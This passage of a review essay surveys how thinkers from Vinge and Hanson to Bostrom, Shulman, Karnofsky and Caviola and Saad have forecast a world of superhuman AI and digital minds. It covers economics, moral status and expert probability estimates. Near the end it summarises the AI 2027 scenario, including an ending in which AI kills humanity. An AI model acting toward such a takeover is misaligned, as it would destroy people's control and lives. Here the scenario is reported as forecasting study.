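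| Law and property | Silence, apart from Vinge's guess about rules for telling self from other | Range. Contracts and property survive, but workers could be free, indebted or enslaved | Range. Equally strong rivals may bargain, while a singleton makes its own rules |
| Moral status | Silence. Vinge doubted that our ideas of good and evil would fit | Silence. The forecasts are the same whether or not emulations feel anything | Silence. A mind's goals do not show whether it can suffer |
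| What life is like | Silence, though Vinge published a sketch | Range. Detailed on work and cities, less secure on love and religion | Silence |

The economic view gives the most answers, but they hold only if its conditions are met. None of the views settles the moral status of digital minds, which depends partly on what matters and not only on what will happen. Much of the later work on digital minds tries to address this question.

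### Did "unknowable" stop people thinking?

In 1998 Hanson argued that the word "unknowable" was inaccurate and had become "a mental block" for many intelligent people who might otherwise have thought seriously about the world after a singularity. He wrote that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked those who tried. He cited Sandberg, who had noticed that many discussions ended with someone saying that nobody could predict anything after a singularity. Sandberg compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by calling something the will of God.

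Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke these fans. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that such speculation would be vital if the transition was slow.

Some people did use the idea as Hanson described. In a discussion of robots as our descendants, prompted by an Econlib (2011) post, one reader objected that nobody could predict beyond the singularity and that this was "the whole meaning of it". Vinge's own 2007 talk on long-term thinking is better evidence. He considered only futures without a singularity because he thought planning for the others was impractical.

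However, Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 exchange, expected large, stable organisations to give way to temporary assemblies of small specialised units. Mitchell Porter, who also took part, proposed listing the questions on which scenarios differ and making a table with a cell for every combination of answers. Five yes-or-no questions would give 32 cells, and any empty cell would be a scenario that nobody had worked out. Vinge liked the idea and said a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell.

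A later sample comes from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which published 26 responses to an article on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers. In his reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about twelve that mainly asked whether a singularity or human-level AI would happen, and only three that were mainly about its character and consequences. His original article had said little about consequences, and commentators tend to follow the article they are responding to, so the low number is weak evidence of a mental block.

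Hanson's complaint is believable about casual discussion, but the published record doesn't show that serious analysts stopped writing about the subject. Still, nobody can count the essays that people didn't write because they thought the subject was hopeless.

One of the three responses also shows a danger in continuing to forecast, which is that forecasters may attribute their own views to superhuman minds. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, suggested that superintelligent beings might come to see philosophical problems very differently from us. Chalmers noticed that the views Shanahan imagined for them closely matched Shanahan's own, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists, like Chalmers himself. He thought they were more likely to have insights nobody had anticipated.

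### The approach to the horizon

Someone who thinks we can't foresee a world of superhuman minds can still study how it might begin. As Bostrom noted, total unpredictability would remove any reason to steer the transition, but Vinge's milder claim leaves plenty of reason to try. Vinge used scenarios to look for warning signs and the safest strategies.

His first sign was how programmers built large systems. If they kept to deterministic engineering, in which a person specifies each step, he would bet on software stalling. If they began to succeed with less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought a singularity was likely. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in terms of animals. He also suggested watching for research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers, and for workers who stayed unemployed instead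 of moving to other sectors.

The first of these signs has appeared, a few years later than Vinge guessed. Developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and often have to run experiments to learn what a system will do. As Vinge intended, this sign counts against the future in which software stalls. It is much less useful for predicting how far progress will go, because trained systems could improve for a while and then level off.

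Vinge was especially worried about a very fast transition during an arms race. He imagined two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win permanently. As their spying improved, each would see how close the other was, and in the final hours both would take enormous risks. He thought this could cause human extinction. The forecast requires no knowledge of superhuman minds, because humans would still be making the decisions.

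He also guessed at the pattern of inequality in the years before the transition. Poverty might depend less on which country people lived in, and rich and poor areas might alternate from one city block to the next. His view directed attention to the last years of human control, when people could still use a forecast.

### Digital successors as the next generation

The economic view encouraged analysts to ask instead how humans and digital minds might live together. *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (Hanson, 2012), a response to Chalmers, compared conflicts between humans and digital minds to those between human generations. Generations alive at the same time compete for resources. Older generations also want younger ones to keep their religion, customs and loyalties, and are often disappointed.

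People already have ways to manage both conflicts. Workers save in middle age and live on the savings later, and younger strangers mostly honour these claims, although fraud, taxes and inflation reduce them. Hanson suggested that older generations could also pay later ones to preserve particular values. If someone leaves $1,000 for this purpose and it earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, the fund will hold about $17 million after 200 years. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, the fund's share of total wealth rises about 47-fold. But if the economy also grows by 5 per cent, the share stays the same, so the fund would have no more influence than when it started.

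Courts now enforce few such bequests because people dislike being controlled by the dead. Hanson wanted stronger enforcement, since descendants who depended on contracts among themselves would hesitate to break old ones. He thought this was far more workable than trying to prove that every future AI would keep benign values.

Chalmers had two objections, both based on the difference in power. Humans might have too little to offer superhuman systems, and those systems might have little reason to respect human law. He pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. He thought legal arrangements would work only if the systems already had suitable values.

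In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson replied that distant generations have always differed enormously in power, but conflicts were manageable because neighboring generations had roughly equal power. Even if the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, he argued, the same could be true of each successive generation. He thought Chalmers's worry made sense if a single machine suddenly became far stronger than everyone else, but not simply because growth was fast.

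This is a good argument that the newcomers could keep peace among themselves. Humans are in a worse position because they would live through many generations of faster minds. Hanson considered a similar case, in which a few people from each generation are preserved in plastic and revived over the next thousand generations, and asked why their presence should make conflict unmanageable. It probably wouldn't, but a stable society can still treat its weakest members badly.

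In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argued that other minds only need to be similar enough to us to use trade, contracts, law and treaties. Their values could differ widely from ours, as values do between people who trade today. But traders today usually have something the other side wants and some protection if the deal goes wrong, and Chalmers doubted that humans would have either.

The word "descendant" also makes the comparison seem closer than it may be. Hanson compared instilling approved values in machines to brainwashing children, though he allowed that "value totalitarianism" was one possible response. A reply in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* pointed out that someone could also call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus our child. Human children share most of their nature with their parents before anyone teaches them anything. An emulation would also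 share it, but a mind that engineers built from scratch might not.

### Bostrom's economy of competing minds

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses singletons at length, but one chapter covers a world with many competing digital minds. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to part of that chapter, shows how much of Hanson's economics Bostrom could use. In such a world, humans might live on small savings or state support. Employers might choose emulations that liked working in conditions close to slavery, and switch off each copy when its task was done.

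Bostrom then asked whether such workers would be happy. Employers might pick people who love their jobs, and emulations would be free of injury and many other causes of misery. But evolution gave humans happiness because it served a purpose, and in the new economy happiness might no longer help anyone work harder. As he had feared in 2004, competition might then remove all valuable experience and leave the Earth with an advanced civilisation that benefits nobody.

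One reader of the guide proposed a law that would treat all the copies of a person as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes, a basic income and shared responsibility for crimes. If each unit received $10,000 a year and an emulation cost $500 a year to run, the income would support 20 members who did no paid work. A unit with 40 members would have to earn another $10,000 or run them more slowly, so it could not pass the cost of copying on to others.

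Other readers quickly found difficulties. A copy might change until it was more like a grown child than a duplicate, and the law would need to set a point at which it could leave its unit. If leaving were easy, units could gain votes and income by copying and splitting. A yearly quota on new units might prevent that. Another reader noted that inefficient units would have to protect their property from more efficient ones, and that a power strong enough to protect them permanently would amount to a singleton.

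None of these readers knew in detail what emulations would be like. They could still find weaknesses in a proposed law, because they had some idea of what copying would cost and what people would gain from it.

### What the economics leaves open

Hanson's wage forecast doesn't depend on whether emulations are conscious, but anyone judging whether the outcome is good has to consider it. One participant in the Econlib discussion said that robots without mental states would no more consume wages than a toaster eats bread, so humans would have a very bright future. A reader replied that Hanson would call this hell, since an enormous number of sentient minds might be better even if they were slaves. Both imagined a hugely productive economy but disagreed about whether it would be better with or without minds that could feel.

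In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson compares critics of the emulation era to parents considering disowning a child. He notes that foragers disapproved of farmers, and farmers disapproved of industrial life. He advises critics to learn what emulations would enjoy and take pride in before condemning their era, and accepts that critics might still reject it.

In his Econlib (2016) review, Caplan accused Hanson of presenting the emulation era favourably and then, when challenged, saying that he only wanted to describe the future accurately. Hanson had said that his job was to make readers keep important considerations in mind, not to make them like that world. But those considerations can still favour one side. For example, a forecast that emulations will avoid hunger and disease may be accurate, but readers also need to know what else might happen to emulations before deciding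 whether their lives would be good.

### Digital people and their claims

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wrote the essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He used "digital people" for computer simulations of people living in virtual environments. Like Hanson, he expected that easy copying of these people would make an economy grow very fast. He tried to predict fewer details of daily life than Hanson did, and paid more attention to how good or bad the result could be.

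Karnofsky thought copying digital people would greatly improve social science. Today, a researcher who wants to know whether a career change makes someone happier has to compare different people. With digital people, she could run two copies of the same person, change the career of one and see which was happier. Digital people might therefore understand their society much better than we understand ours, even if their society was harder for us to forecast.

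Karnofsky also expected that whoever controlled a virtual environment could make a society extremely stable. For example, the software might reset the environment whenever someone threatened the ruler. Such a society would be easy to forecast for anyone who knew its rules, but the rules would depend on who wrote them. He left open whether the outcome would be wonderful or terrible, because so much would depend on how the society was first set up. Vinge studied the transition for a similar reason.

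Shulman and Bostrom (2020) take up the moral questions more directly in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They start from the familiar forecast that copying digital minds pushes wages towards the cost of running a machine, then ask what a population of such minds could reasonably claim from everyone else. If a government promised each digital mind a fixed income, its bill would double whenever the population did, so the promise could absorb any amount of wealth.

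Digital minds might also gain more than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as many months of life, not counting any extra experience from running faster. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" if its interests deserve more weight than a human's because of its higher moral status.

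There are many ways to be a super-beneficiary. Engineers might remove the boredom that makes human pleasures fade, or build minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Shulman and Bostrom go through several theories of well-being and argue that because there are so many routes, at least one is likely to work. They do not predict which of these minds anyone will build.

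They also explain why it is hard to compare how strongly two minds want things. Economists often represent what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number. Suppose one mind assigns 2 to a concert and 1 to a walk, while another assigns 2,000 and 1,000. Both will make the same choices, even among gambles, because multiplying all the numbers by a thousand doesn't change what either prefers. An economist can therefore predict both minds' choices without knowing whether the second cares more, but a government deciding which of them to help would need to know that.

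One could instead weight each mind's wishes by its bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom object that this comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak. The same objection applies to Hanson's contracts if they are treated as a complete account of what digital minds and humans owe each other, though contracts might still prevent conflict between them.

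Shulman and Bostrom assume, without trying to prove it, that suitably designed AI could be conscious. They call for new norms and institutions and for planning about which minds to create, because many of our moral intuitions assume human limits that digital minds need not have. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman likewise warn that current human norms will not always suit minds so different from ours.

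### Asking experts for probabilities

By 2025 researchers were asking for probabilities on some of these questions. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

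Caviola and Saad used "digital mind" more narrowly than Hanson's work requires, to mean a computer system that can have subjective experience. They also counted only systems that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimates for creation by a given date were 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040 and 65 per cent by 2100.

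The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 per cent among digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion. But people who study digital minds probably find them more plausible than most experts do, and Caviola and Saad warn that this may have biased their sample.

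They then asked how fast the population would grow if the first digital mind were an AI system created by 2040. They measured the population by its total capacity to benefit or suffer, not by the number of minds. The median participant expected digital minds to match a million humans on this measure within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. The averages were much longer, at 33, 89 and 498 years, even though they excluded everyone who answered "never". A few participants expected growth to take centuries.

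One calculation in the report shows why many expected fast growth. If a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, roughly 10^15 operations a second, a trillion minds need 10^27. The computing power used to train AI systems was growing 4.6-fold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it three times as effective every year. Together, these gains increased effective computing power about 14-fold a year, enough to go from a million minds to a trillion in a little over five years. But developers can increase the power used for training by moving chips from other work, so the world's total supply may grow much more slowly.

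Caviola and Saad also ran into Vinge's problem of fluid selves. They considered telling participants how to decide where one digital mind ends and another begins, but could not find a suitable rule. They expected most answers not to depend on one. A participant suggested that any experience in today's language models might be scattered in small amounts across a huge number of brief moments. The total could then already be large, even though no system qualified as a digital mind by the survey's definition.

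Many of the survey's questions are about how humans will react. Participants expected people to disagree widely about whether digital minds exist. They thought there might be moderate public support for basic protection from harm within a decade, but that support for full civil rights would stay limited. They did not agree on whether the lives of digital minds would be good overall.

Most of the social questions cover only the first ten years after a digital mind appears. Caviola and Saad trust the participants' reasons more than their numbers, because the subject is speculative and has few precedents. The answers will also be hard to grade, because there is no accepted test for experience in a machine. The median participant gave a 4.5 per cent chance that a digital mind would exist by 2025, and that date has passed, but no one has been able to determine whether one does.

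### Automated economies and *AI 2027*

Economists have applied reasoning like Hanson's to AI without assuming emulations. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) how a few essential tasks can hold back a largely automated economy. Suppose an economy needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, and people divide their time equally among them. If machines take over nine tasks at no cost, everyone can move to the tenth, and output rises tenfold. Output cannot rise further until someone improves or automates the tenth task, however good the machines become at the other nine.

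Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Human wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. The wage result closely resembles Hanson's but doesn't depend on emulations. Both papers treat computers as equipment, which is enough to forecast output but leaves out whether the machines have interests of their own.

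*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), gave a more detailed forecast, a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. Alexander is the psychiatrist who had doubted that emulations would stay human. The early part of the scenario extends trends in computing power and AI research. The later part relies more on the goals of the leading AI systems and governments, and on exercises in which people played those roles. The scenario includes a race between the United States and China, much like the one that had worried Vinge.

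Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote that their forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, partly because AI's effects on the world would begin to compound in 2027. They compared predicting the course of superhuman AI to predicting a third world war, except that AI would be an even larger departure from past cases. They still thought the attempt was worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for armies to rehearse wars they have never fought. They wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills humanity, and another in which developers slow down and a small group of people keeps control.
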